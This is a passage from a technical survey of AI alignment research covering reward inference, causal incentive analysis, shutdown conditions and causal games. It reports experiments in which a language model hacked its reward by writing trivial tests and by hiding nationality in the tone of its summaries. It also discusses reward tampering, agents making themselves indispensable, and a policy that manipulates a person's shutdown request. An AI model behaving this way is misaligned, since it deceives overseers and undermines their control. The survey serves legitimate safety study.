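Random mistakes weaken the evidence about a person's preferences, but a systematic bias can reverse it. Suppose an evening coffee gives the owner 3 points of pleasure but takes away 5 through lost sleep, while herbal tea is worth 0. Coffee leaves her 2 points worse off. But when she chooses, she gives the lost sleep only half its proper weight because it affects her tomorrow, so coffee seems to be worth 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. With β = 1, she chooses coffee on about 62 evenings in 100.

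A robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that coffee is worth half a point more to her than tea, and starts to make it for her. If it already knows how much she enjoys the coffee, it infers that a bad night is worth −2.5 points to her instead of −5. More data makes the robot more confident in the wrong answer, because a noisy chooser who was 2 points worse off with coffee would drink it on only 12 evenings in 100. No value of β solves this, since the formula never assigns the worse of two options a probability above one half.

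A robot that knew its owner's bias could correct for it, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal whether she has one. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner that turns it into behaviour. The planner contains all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, such as one that produces the behaviour whatever the reward. If the owner drinks coffee every evening, she may be a perfect planner who likes coffee, a perfectly bad planner who hates it and always picks the worst option, or someone with no preferences who is following a routine.

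This ambiguity is worse than the one Ng and Russell found. Watching an optimal agent in enough different environments resolves much of theirs, but when the planner is unknown, one can be chosen to fit her behaviour in every environment. Asking her doesn't settle the matter either, because her answer is more behaviour that the planner has to explain.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, does not help. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. All three explanations of the coffee habit are close to the shortest possible, because a short program can build each one from the behaviour. Reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't separate a person's real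 preferences from their opposite. They also argued, without proving it, that any sensible account of a person is longer than these degenerate ones, because it would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

They concluded that reward inference needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about preferences or rationality that can't be learned from observation. People routinely agree about when someone is acting against her own interests, so they presumably share some of these assumptions. Boltzmann rationality is also a normative assumption, and the coffee example shows that it can be a bad one.

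### How wrong the model can be

A slightly wrong assumption may still be useful. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors are harmless when the robot has unlimited data. They counted an error as harmless if the inferred reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

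A model that assumes perfect optimality fails both standards if it contains any error. But a Boltzmann-rational model meets the weaker standard if the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often, whatever pattern her mistakes follow. The evening coffee drinker breaks this condition because her most frequent choice is not her best one. The model meets the stronger standard only if its sole error is in β. A wrong β multiplies the inferred rewards by a positive constant, which leaves every ranking unchanged. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the error in β may depend on the reward function.

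Despite that theorem, β still matters for a robot that can be switched off. In the off-switch game, whether the robot defers to the human depends on how its confidence compares with her reliability, so a wrong β can change its decision even if it has ranked her preferences correctly.

In both models, even a small error in the discount factor or the transition function can make a large difference, as Skalse and Abate proved after first presuming that it would make little. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1. However small the error in the discount factor, no guarantee of a distance below 0.5 is possible, and two reward functions that far apart are almost unrelated.

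For example, the owner's reward function could give her 1,000 points for entering the kitchen and take them back when she leaves, with an adjustment for discounting that makes the gains and losses cancel exactly. These gains and losses don't affect her behaviour, so the robot can't tell whether they are there. If the robot's discount factor is wrong by 0.01, they no longer cancel and leave 10 points for every step in the kitchen, as much as the right drink is worth.

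A second theorem concerns small errors in the observed behaviour. An owner who barely prefers coffee and one who barely prefers tea both choose each drink about half the time, so a tiny error in the measured frequencies can reverse the inferred preference. This mistake does the owner little harm, because she hardly cares which drink she gets. The distance measure doesn't account for the strength of a preference, so it treats the mistake as a complete reversal.

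Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They also proved that, in the worst case, when actions are continuous, a human model can be arbitrarily close to the truth and still lead to an error more than half the largest possible. But the proof relies on a person whose behaviour is unusual at the actions in the data set. If the probabilities of the person's actions vary smoothly enough with the reward parameters, a condition called strong log-concavity, the average squared error in the inferred parameters is at most a constant times the error in the human model.

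They then tested this with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad, and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The robot had to infer the pad's position from this behaviour. The researchers started with a model of a near-optimal player and gradually mixed in the imitation policy. The error in the inferred position fell steadily as the model improved, and small errors in the model never caused large errors in the position.

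Skalse and Abate object that strong log-concavity is hard to interpret, and that the squared distance between reward functions is a poor measure of whether they recommend the same behaviour. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition. The Lunar Lander test also had only one unknown number, the position of the pad, so it could not include hidden payments like those in the kitchen. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions can remove such cases, provided the true one is still among them. Reward inference is therefore safer the more designers already know about what the person wants.

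### People who may or may not be teaching

In an assistance game, the robot can also misread a person because she may be choosing her actions to inform it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compared a "literal" human, who acts noisily on her own preferences, with a "pedagogic" one, who chooses actions to inform a literal robot. A literal robot assumes the human is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes she is pedagogic.

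They proved that in any game with a shared payoff, a pedagogic robot with a literal human does no better than a literal robot with a pedagogic human. The literal robot is the best response to a literal human, so replacing it with a pedagogic robot can't raise the payoff. The payoff stays the same or rises if the human switches from literal to pedagogic while the robot stays literal. If a robot can't tell which kind of human it has, it is therefore safer to assume the human is literal.

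Data from an earlier experiment gave a stronger result. Sixty people moved through grids in which each of three tile colours was either safe or lost them 2 points. Half of them knew that a learner would watch them and that they would earn a bonus based on the learner's score. The literal robot inferred the tile values more accurately than the pedagogic robot when people were not teaching. It also did slightly better when they were, although the difference was not statistically significant. Among the people asked to teach, the pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70%.

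A mixture of the two models predicted people's actions much better, but giving it to the pedagogic robot did not improve the robot's guesses about the tiles. Milli and Dragan explain this with a small example in which one model assigns nine observed actions four times the probability that another does, yet is worse at identifying the preferences behind them. A human model can therefore get better at predicting what a person will do without getting better at inferring why she does it.

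### Better models, and people without a reward function

One reply is to build known biases into the model. If the robot knows that the coffee drinker gives tomorrow half its proper weight, it infers the true penalty for her lost sleep, 5 points, from the same 62 evenings. Hong and colleagues cite work by Chan, Critch and Dragan which found that a person with a known bias can reveal more about her reward than an optimal person does. But it is hard to know which bias she has and how strong it is.

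Researchers can also try to learn the human model from data. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah and others tried this in 2019 with demonstrations from similar tasks and found it difficult without prior knowledge, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest. The Minecraft study avoided the problem because the researchers knew each player's blueprint, which a robot would not be given outside an experiment.

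*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* keeps the Boltzmann formula but varies β between comparisons, so that judgements that are probably biased count for less. This limits the damage from a bias but doesn't reverse it. A robot that sets β to zero for the evening coffees ignores them, but it doesn't learn that its owner would be better off with tea. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* deals with a person who is still discovering what she likes. Her estimates of her own rewards may be wrong at first, but the method assumes that they converge on the truth, so it doesn't help with a permanent bias.

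Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, rejects the assumption, shared by all these methods, that a person has a fixed reward function to find. He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A reward function gives every outcome a number and so ranks all of them. If Berlin is right, any such ranking misrepresents some of what people value, and treating the human's values as a hidden parameter does not solve the problem. Spizzirri adds that an advanced AI system would change the circumstances in which people formed their values.

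Adding noise can't make up for a missing reward function. Suppose someone usually picks tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea. The Boltzmann formula would require tea to be worth more than coffee, coffee more than cocoa, and cocoa more than tea, which is impossible. Still, the objection depends on a disputed view of values, and Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often good enough for limited tools that people monitor. The objection is a much bigger problem for plans to give autonomous systems a final account of what people want than it is for such tools.

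### What came with the machinery

Boltzmann rationality spread through IRL partly because it is convenient. It gives every action some probability, so one mistake doesn't make the data impossible under the model, and it needs only one extra parameter. Assistance games don't mathematically require it. The coordinator reduction doesn't use it, Malik and colleagues' update works with many other models of choice, and Wängberg and colleagues solved the off-switch game without it.

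The need to assume some relationship between behaviour and preferences came with IRL, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that neither more observation nor a preference for simple explanations removes it. Researchers who doubt the Boltzmann formula can replace it and keep most of the theory. The reward function is harder to give up because it is part of the game's definition, so researchers who agree with Spizzirri have to abandon θ, the parameter the robot is supposed to learn.

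## Causal incentive analysis built from influence diagrams and structural causal models

In causal incentive analysis, a designer starts from a graph of which variables affect which, assumes that the agent pursues its objective as well as possible, and works out from the arrows which variables the agent could gain by knowing or changing. The designer can do this before training anything, and often without a model of the person the agent serves, which an assistance game needs.

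### The hybrid model

A structural causal influence model, or SCIM (pronounced "skim"), combines an influence diagram's distinction between facts, choices and goals with Pearl's account of the effects of interventions, both of which the analysis needs. It is a tuple ⟨*G*, *E*, *F*, *P*⟩. *G* is a causal influence diagram, an acyclic graph whose variables are divided into chance, decision and utility nodes. *E* contains a noise term for every node, and *P* is a probability distribution that makes the noise terms independent. *F* gives every chance and utility node a function that computes its value from its direct causes and its noise.

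A SCIM leaves the functions for its decision nodes unspecified, and the agent supplies them by choosing a policy. Every variable then has a function, so the SCIM becomes an ordinary structural causal model, and Pearl's definitions of interventions and counterfactuals apply without change. An optimal policy maximises the expected sum of the utility nodes.

Most of the formalism behind causal incentive analysis was old. Influence diagrams date from the mid-1970s, and *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*, by Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, calls them a "de facto standard" for Bayesian decision problems. Analysts used them to help people make better decisions, whereas Everitt and colleagues used them to predict what a system trained on some objective would do. The statistician A. P. Dawid had proposed combining influence diagrams with structural causal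 models in 2002, under the name "functional influence diagram", and the 2021 paper made the combination fully formal. Dawid himself preferred a simpler approach to causality, one that adds very little to standard statistics, over those that introduce deterministic functions (Dawid, 2014).

Everitt and colleagues insist on causal arrows because influence diagrams alone do not settle whether an agent benefits from controlling a variable. Suppose an agent sets *D* to 0 or 1, a variable *X* copies *D*, and the agent's utility is *X* + *D*. The utility could also be written as 2*D*, with no arrow from *X*. Both diagrams give the same probabilities under every policy, and both count as causal by a definition that influence-diagram researchers had used since the 1990s. But the agent benefits from controlling *X* only in the first. If *X* really affects utility, an agent that chooses 1 gets a utility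 of 2, and would get only 1 if *X* had stayed at 0.

### What an admissions model could gain by knowing

The paper's fairness example is a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. Race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects her education, and her education affects her university grade. The model observes her school and gender. Its utility is accuracy, which depends on the predicted and actual grades. The paper assumes that gender has no effect on grades.

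A variable has value of information if the agent could get higher expected utility by observing it before deciding. In the drinks problem, seeing the owner's mug was worth 6 points to a robot that couldn't ask. Ronald Howard defined the concept in 1966. It applies only to variables that the decision doesn't affect, since the agent cannot observe the consequences of a choice before making it.

The graphical test for value of information relies on d-separation, a rule from the 1980s for deciding whether one variable can carry information about another. Observing the middle variable of a chain of causes blocks the path, and so does observing a common cause of two variables. Where two arrows meet head to head, the path is blocked unless the meeting point or one of its effects is observed. To test a variable, the analyst adds an arrow from it to the decision, if there isn't one already. The variable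 passes if, given the decision and everything else the agent observes, an open path connects it to a utility node downstream of the decision.

High school passes the test because the model observes neither education nor grade, which leaves the path from school through education and grade to accuracy open. Gender fails because both of its paths to accuracy are blocked. Its only arrow leads to the predicted grade, and the path forward from there to accuracy is blocked because the test treats the decision as known. The other path runs from the predicted grade back to high school and on through education, and it is blocked because the model observes the school.

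Everitt and colleagues describe this test as sound and complete. Soundness means that a variable that fails has no value of information in any SCIM with that graph, whatever the SCIM's functions and probabilities. Completeness means that a variable that passes has value of information in at least one such SCIM, so no sound test using only the graph could rule out more variables. Passing therefore shows only that an incentive is possible. For example, if every high school taught equally well, the high school variable would still pass the test even though observing it would be useless.

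Earlier researchers had proved soundness. A 1999 attempt to prove completeness used a slightly different test that, taken literally, would not have detected the value of high school here. Everitt and colleagues gave the first correct proof of completeness for a single decision, and two other groups later found it independently.

The group introduced the response incentive in a 2020 preprint, whose material went into the 2021 paper. A policy responds to a variable if, for some setting of the noise, intervening on that variable would change the decision. The variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. The test is whether a directed path runs from the variable to the decision after deleting the arrows into the decision from observations that carry no useful information. In the admissions graph, this removes gender's arrow but leaves the path from race to high school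 to predicted grade, so race has a response incentive and gender doesn't.

Response incentives connect the framework to fairness research. In 2017, Kusner and colleagues defined a decision as counterfactually unfair if changing a sensitive attribute, such as race, would change the decision. Everitt and colleagues proved that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. The graphical rule from Kusner's group flags both race and gender, because a policy could use either. The new test flags only the one that improves accuracy when used.

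Race has no value of information in this graph because the model already has the school as an input, and adding race would not improve its prediction. The prediction still depends on race through the school. If the university hides the school from the model, no path leads from race to the prediction, so the response incentive disappears. Race then has value of information because it helps predict the hidden school. If a remaining input correlates with race, the model will benefit from using it.

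### What a recommender could gain by changing

The safety example is an algorithm that chooses posts for a user and earns utility from her clicks. Her original opinions affect a model of those opinions, which the algorithm observes before it chooses. The posts affect her clicks both directly and by influencing her opinions.

Suppose a user is a moderate who clicks on 40% of apolitical posts and 30% of political ones. A run of political posts would polarise her, and she would then click on 60% of political posts. An algorithm that maximises clicks shows her political posts, although she currently prefers apolitical ones.

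A variable has value of control if the agent could achieve higher expected utility by also choosing the function that determines it. The idea goes back to Ross Shachter, who gave an incomplete test for it in 1986. Everitt and colleagues supplied a sound and complete test, which requires a directed path from the variable to a utility node after the same deletion of useless observations. Every chance node in the recommender's graph meets this condition, including the user's original opinions. The algorithm could gain if those opinions had been more predictable from the start, but its choice of posts cannot change them.

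The group's earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), defined an "intervention incentive" and tested for it by looking for a path to a utility node. Carey (2020) objected in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that such definitions count outcomes the agent can't bring about, and so overstate the incentives that shape its policy.

The instrumental control incentive, the other new concept, counts only what the agent can influence. A variable *X* has one if, for every optimal policy and some alternative decision *d*,

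E[*U*(*X*_d) | observations] ≠ E[*U* | observations].

Here *U*(*X*_d) is the agent's utility if it kept its actual decision but *X* took the value it would have had under *d*. The optimal recommender shows political posts and gets clicks on 60% of them. If it showed the same posts to a user with the opinions she would have had after seeing apolitical posts, it would get clicks on 30%. Because these rates differ, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on her influenced opinions.

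Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, explain the definition by imagining two copies of the decision, one that acts on the world only through *X* and one that acts in every other way. There is an incentive if the first copy affects utility. Even this new concept corresponds to an earlier one in causal inference, which Pearl called a natural indirect effect in 2001.

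The test is a directed path from the decision through *X* to a utility node. In the recommender's graph, only influenced opinions and clicks lie on such a path. The test is sound because, without such a path, either the decision can't affect *X* or *X* can't affect utility, and in both cases the two expectations are equal. The completeness proof constructs a SCIM with an incentive for any graph that has the path.

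To remove the incentive to influence the user's opinions, Everitt and colleagues changed the algorithm's objective. The new algorithm earns utility from predicted clicks, which depend on the posts and on a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. This removes the arrow from influenced opinions to utility, which also removes the path from posts to utility through her opinions. In the example, political posts now score 30 and apolitical posts 40, so the algorithm shows her apolitical posts. It still has an instrumental control incentive on predicted clicks, so it continues to choose posts she would like.

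The redesign works only if the click model predicts what the original user would do. If its training data came from people whom earlier posts had polarised, the model would bring back the 60% figure. The paper suggests training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if offered alone. The new objective also doesn't stop posts from changing her opinions as a side effect, because an instrumental control incentive concerns only changes that benefit the agent.

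| Concept | Question about a variable *X* | Graphical test | What existed before the group's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Could the agent do better by observing *X*? | An open path from *X* to utility, given the decision and other observations | Definition, test and soundness proof |
| Response incentive | Would every optimal policy respond to a change in *X*? | A directed path from *X* to the decision, after deleting useless observations | None of it |
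| Value of control | Could the agent do better by setting *X*? | A directed path from *X* to utility, after the same deletion | Definition and an incomplete test |
| Instrumental control incentive | Does the agent gain or lose through its influence on *X*? | A directed path from the decision through *X* to utility | None of it |

### Removing the path

The redrawn recommender suggests a general method for removing an unwanted incentive, which is to find the path that creates it and change the objective so that the path no longer leads to utility. The method needs no probabilities, and it suits systems that people design because the designer already knows many of the arrows, such as those into the reward.

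*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the diagrams to analyse agents that might tamper with their own reward, either by altering the function that calculates it or by corrupting the function's input. The paper gives design principles that prevent each kind of tampering from becoming an instrumental goal. One design evaluates future states with a frozen copy of the current reward function, so the agent gains nothing by changing the function.

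Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, recognised that several such proposals took the same approach. They call a part of the world "delicate", such as a user's political beliefs, if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. Their path-specific objective scores an action as though the delicate part had developed as it would under some default action, while everything else responds normally. The designer can estimate how the delicate part would develop by simulating a trusted policy, by using a rule for how it usually changes, or by holding it at its present value. The estimate must not depend on the agent's action, or the agent would again have an incentive to influence the delicate part.

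In a small example of a path-specific objective, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can barge them into a river. An ordinary agent does this and takes the short path. With an objective that holds the person's position fixed, the short path scores nothing while they are standing there, so the agent takes the long one. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because it is now clear. A large penalty for barging would also work here, but the method is meant for cases where nobody knows how to write the penalty.

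The framework covers earlier proposals by several groups. The frozen reward function and the redrawn recommender both hold the delicate part at a fixed value. "Decoupled approval", which rewards an agent for a different action from the one it took, corresponds to simulating a default policy. Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that all of these methods assume the delicate part is stable, so that an agent with no reason to influence it is unlikely to damage it by accident. Earlier papers had not acknowledged this assumption.

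The recommender simulation deliberately violated this assumption. Simulated users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. Path-specific objectives slowed but did not stop the drift in preferences. They did not meaningfully reduce accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time. Preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random.

Shutdown is harder to reduce to a missing path in the diagram. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) model a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot first decides how to steer the conversation, which affects whether the person asks it to stop, and then decides whether to obey. This model improves on the off-switch game by allowing any human behaviour, including behaviour that no Boltzmann formula fits. It also separates the decision to obey from the shutdown itself, since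 even if a system obeys, it might have created other agents that keep running.

An older proposal, utility indifference, gives the agent a compensating reward if it receives a shutdown instruction, so that it is equally well off either way. This removes the instrumental control incentive on the instruction. But the agent still has no reason to maintain the shutdown mechanism or to make sure the person receives the information she needs.

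Carey and Everitt therefore define three conditions that together protect her. The system is obedient if it shuts down whenever she asks. She is vigilant if she asks whenever, given what she knows, she would expect to be better off with it shut down. The system is cautious if shutting it down would leave her with at least zero utility, the neutral level. If the system is obedient and she is vigilant, it keeps running only when she expects to be at least as well off as if it stopped. So her expected utility is at least what she would get from always shutting it down, which caution keeps at zero or above.

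Caution is needed because a system could otherwise make itself indispensable, so that even a vigilant person would never choose to stop it. A system can also shut down at the right times without the person's instructions controlling it in the intended way. For example, one policy in the paper works out what the person really wants and shuts down when it should, but it manipulates her request and then does the opposite of what she asks.

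### What the graph leaves out

Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), describes the main limitations of the approach. The tests detect whether an incentive can exist but not how strong it is. If polarised users clicked on 41% of political posts instead of 60%, the algorithm would have almost nothing to gain from polarising them, but the graph and the test's result would be the same. Two designs with the same graph can therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Carey's shutdown conditions also depend on how the person and the system respond to each other, which an arrow can't represent.

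The analyst also has to know the graph. For the recommender, a path-specific objective requires either a model of how posts change preferences or data on how preferences develop without interference. Such data may be expensive for companies to collect, and most leading AI systems have no explicit causal model to consult. Richens and Everitt offer some hope by proving that an agent able to cope with changes in its world must have learned a causal model of it. Carey replies that real systems cope with only some changes, and that whatever causal knowledge they have is spread over many weights, where designers can't easily find or modify it.

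Measuring the strength of an incentive can require assumptions that no experiment can fully test. The 30% figure in the recommender example describes a user who saw political posts but has the opinions she would have formed after seeing apolitical ones, and nobody can observe the same user in both situations. Response incentives involve a similar counterfactual comparison. The graphical tests avoid this problem because they don't calculate the quantity. Path-specific objectives do require estimating a similar quantity, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond a single time step, experiments can't generally identify it without further assumptions.

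The 2021 theorems cover one agent making one decision. An analyst can treat a whole policy as a single decision, which hides which decision has the incentive, or hold later decisions fixed, which may be unrealistic. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) proposes causal games as the basis for an extension to several agents.

Carey also concedes that only a few projects have tried to use the concepts in practical experiments. He mentions the recommender simulation and a 2024 study by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, who devised a behavioural version of the instrumental control incentive and applied it to language models.

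### Tests on language models since 2025

The most substantial experimental use since then is *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a training method from Google DeepMind. It addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on all the rewards that follow, whereas MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later.

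In a causal influence diagram of ordinary training, paths run from an action through all the later states and rewards to the agent's utility, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on each of them. Under MONA, the incentive covers only the state, reward and approval at the current step. The redrawn recommender is a special case in which the environment supplies no reward.

The researchers tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. The model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. It earned reward for code that passed those tests and for tests that were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on tests it had not written. The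 model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward and wrote better code. Both methods used the same reward signals, and the result held on average over ten runs of each. The setting was artificial because the researchers had prompted the model to behave like a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

A second experiment comes close to testing a response incentive directly. The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply and the MONA model's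 did not change.

They also restored the hack by changing how they calculated approval. They ran a frozen copy of the decision-maker on each summary and rewarded the result, instead of judging whether the summary looked useful. The summariser soon learned to send the frozen model the same hidden signals, as the graph would suggest, because the new approval signal opens a path from the summary through the loan decision to the reward.

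The diagram does more to explain why MONA works than where the method came from. In 2014, Paul Christiano had already proposed training agents on approval, and the MONA theorem is straightforward to prove once the graph is drawn. The theorem also shows that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives approval. Removing an incentive from training doesn't guarantee that a model won't hack its reward for another reason, such as a goal it acquired elsewhere. MONA may also prevent a model from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they judged that those systems could still do only limited harm.

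*Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, takes a behavioural approach to a similar question. It gives agents office-like tasks in which documents, logs and deadlines make a shortcut tempting. Two versions of each task permit the shortcut, but it helps the agent in only one. Since permission is the same in both versions, an agent that takes the shortcut more often when it helps is responding to its usefulness. By counting choices, the comparison can measure how often usefulness changes behaviour without a complete causal graph of the agent's world.

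## Causal games built from multi-agent influence diagrams

Causal games extend causal influence diagrams to several agents who take each other's choices into account, as a robot and its owner do in an assistance game. They build on the multi-agent influence diagram (MAID), which Koller and Milch designed to reduce the computation needed to find equilibria in large games.

### Compressing and splitting a game

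*Reasoning about Causality in Games* illustrates the diagrams with a signalling game. An applicant, who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. An employer's automated hiring system observes whether she has a degree, but not her temperament, and decides whether to offer her a job. She gains 5 points from a job, and loses 1 point by going to university if she is hard-working or 2 if she is lazy. The employer gains 3 points by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

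Game theorists often draw such a game as a tree that branches at every chance event and every choice. This tree has seven branching points and eight endings. A MAID has one node per variable, so it needs only five, for temperament, university, job offer and each side's utility. The tree needs extra markings to show which branching points the hiring system cannot tell apart, whereas the MAID shows this by having no arrow from temperament to job offer. The difference in size grows quickly with the number of variables. A game with 20 yes-or-no variables can have over a million endings, but if each variable depends directly on at most three others, no table in the MAID needs more than eight rows. Trees are still clearer for games in which one move ends play and another leads to many more moves.

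Koller and Milch call one decision strategically relevant to another if the agent making the second needs to consider the decision rule for the first. To test this, the analyst adds a node for that rule, with an arrow into the decision it governs. The rule is relevant if the new node is connected to the second agent's utility by a path that is open under d-separation, given what that agent sees and does. In the hiring game, the path runs from the applicant's rule to her university decision, back to her temperament, and on to the employer's utility. Two arrows on this path point into the university decision, and the path is open because the hiring system observes that decision. What the system can infer about temperament from a degree depends on which applicants get one. The hiring rule is also relevant to the applicant, since it determines whether a degree is worth having. Each rule depends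 on the other, so the analyst has to solve for them together.

Suppose instead that the employer cares only about degrees, gaining from graduates what it gained from hard workers and losing on non-graduates what it lost on lazy ones. Temperament no longer affects its utility, so the open path disappears. The analyst can now solve the hiring rule first, and the best rule is to hire only graduates. The applicant's best reply is to go to university, which earns her 4 or 3 points instead of 0. In a larger game, solving each cluster of interdependent decisions in turn can take far less computation than solving everything at once.

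### Subgames and slips

In 2021 Hammond and colleagues used this structure to bring two standard ideas from game trees into MAIDs. One is the subgame, a part of the game that players can solve without reference to the rest. Subgames help to rule out equilibria that rest on empty threats. In the variant where only degrees matter, there is a Nash equilibrium in which the hiring system rejects everybody and so nobody studies. Neither side gains by changing alone, because no graduate ever applies. But if one did, rejecting her would leave the employer 4 points worse off than hiring her. The usual remedy, subgame perfection, requires the players' strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame. The tree for this game has no subgame smaller than itself, because the system never knows the applicant's temperament, so the empty threat survives. The MAID has a subgame containing only the job offer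 and the employer's utility, and requiring an equilibrium there rules out the threat.

The other idea, trembling-hand perfection, requires that a strategy remain a best response even if the other players occasionally make mistakes. Suppose one warehouse robot can work quickly or slowly, and another can patrol to repair breakages but sometimes gets in the first robot's way. If the second robot patrols only when the first works quickly, the first earns 2 points either way. If the second robot sometimes does the opposite by mistake, working quickly earns slightly more than 2 and working slowly earns slightly less, so only working quickly meets the requirement.

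The group also proved that Nash and trembling-hand equilibria are the same in a tree and its equivalent MAID, so game theorists can keep using both concepts when they switch to MAIDs. However, a policy in a MAID randomises separately at each decision, so there may be no equilibrium if an agent forgets its earlier choices. Sufficient recall, a condition from Koller and Milch's work, prevents this by requiring that an agent's own decisions not depend on each other in a circle.

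### Adding causes

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* credits Koller and Milch with the first synthesis of Pearl's causation and game theory. But the arrows in their MAIDs need not be causal, so these diagrams can support predictions without supporting questions about interventions. In 2023, Hammond, Fox, Everitt, Carey, Abate and Wooldridge closed this gap with the causal game, a MAID whose arrows remain causal whatever policies the agents adopt. A structural causal game also gives each variable a noise term, as a SCIM does, which allows counterfactual questions.

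Pearl's interventions replace one equation and leave the others unchanged, which can fail when agents respond to each other. If a new law sends everyone to university and the employer hears about it, the employer will probably change its hiring rule too.

To represent this, the 2023 paper gives every variable an extra parent, called a mechanism node. For a decision, this node holds the agent's decision rule, such as "hire all graduates". For any other variable, it holds the numbers that govern it, such as the 50% chance of being hard-working. Arrows between mechanism nodes show what each agent takes into account when it chooses its rule. The applicant's rule and the hiring rule point at each other, so this part of the diagram can contain loops. The modeller also has to state how agents choose, usually by assuming that each one plays a best response to the others. The framework also allows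 agents that settle for a good enough rule. Since a game may have several equilibria, the answer to a question about it is a set of values.

A post-policy intervention changes an ordinary node after the agents have chosen their policies, so they cannot adapt to it. The analyst solves the game first and then makes the change. A pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism node before the game is solved, and its effects spread along the arrows to the other agents' policies. The distinction depends on whether the agents know about the change when they choose their policies, not on the order of moves within the game.

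### Three questions about one applicant

The hiring game has three types of equilibrium:

| Equilibrium | Who goes to university | Whom the system hires | Applicant's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody studies | No one | Everyone without a degree; it would hire a graduate with some probability *q* | 5 |
| Some study | Half of the hard-working, none of the lazy | All graduates and 80% of the others | 4 |
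| Everybody studies | Everyone | All graduates; it would hire others at most 60% of the time | 3.5 |

One predictive question is how well off the applicant is, given that she went to university. This observation rules out the equilibrium in which nobody studies, but the answer still depends on which other equilibrium is played. She scores 4 if only hard-working applicants study, and 3.5 on average if everybody does.

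An interventional question is how well off the applicant would be if someone forced her to go to university. If the hiring system's rule is already fixed, this is a post-policy intervention. Her attendance is no longer evidence about her temperament, so studying lowers her score by 1.5 points on average. She scores 3.5 in the two equilibria where the system hires all graduates. In the one where nobody studies, she scores 5*q* − 1.5, where *q* is the probability that the system hires a graduate, so her score can be as low as −1.5. If the employer knows in advance that every applicant will go, the intervention is pre-policy. The best rule is to hire all graduates, since half of them are hard-working, and she scores 3.5 whatever the original equilibrium.

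The paper also considers an announced lottery that sends each applicant to university with probability ½. A degree then carries no information, so the system hires everyone and the applicant's average payoff is 4.25. The original game's equilibria can't be used to predict this outcome, because applicants don't choose by lottery in any of them.

One counterfactual question is how well off an applicant who did not go to university would have been if she had gone. To answer it, the analyst updates the probabilities of her temperament given that she did not go, then changes her choice and recalculates. In the equilibrium where some study, an applicant without a degree is lazy with probability ⅔, so studying would have taken 5/3 off her score on average. She would have been hired and scored about 3.33, less than the 3.5 for an applicant about whom nothing is known. If nobody studies, her choice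 reveals nothing about her temperament, and the answer is again 5*q* − 1.5. The paper gives 3.5 as the only answer, but under the equilibria it lists, that is correct only if nobody studies and *q* is 1.

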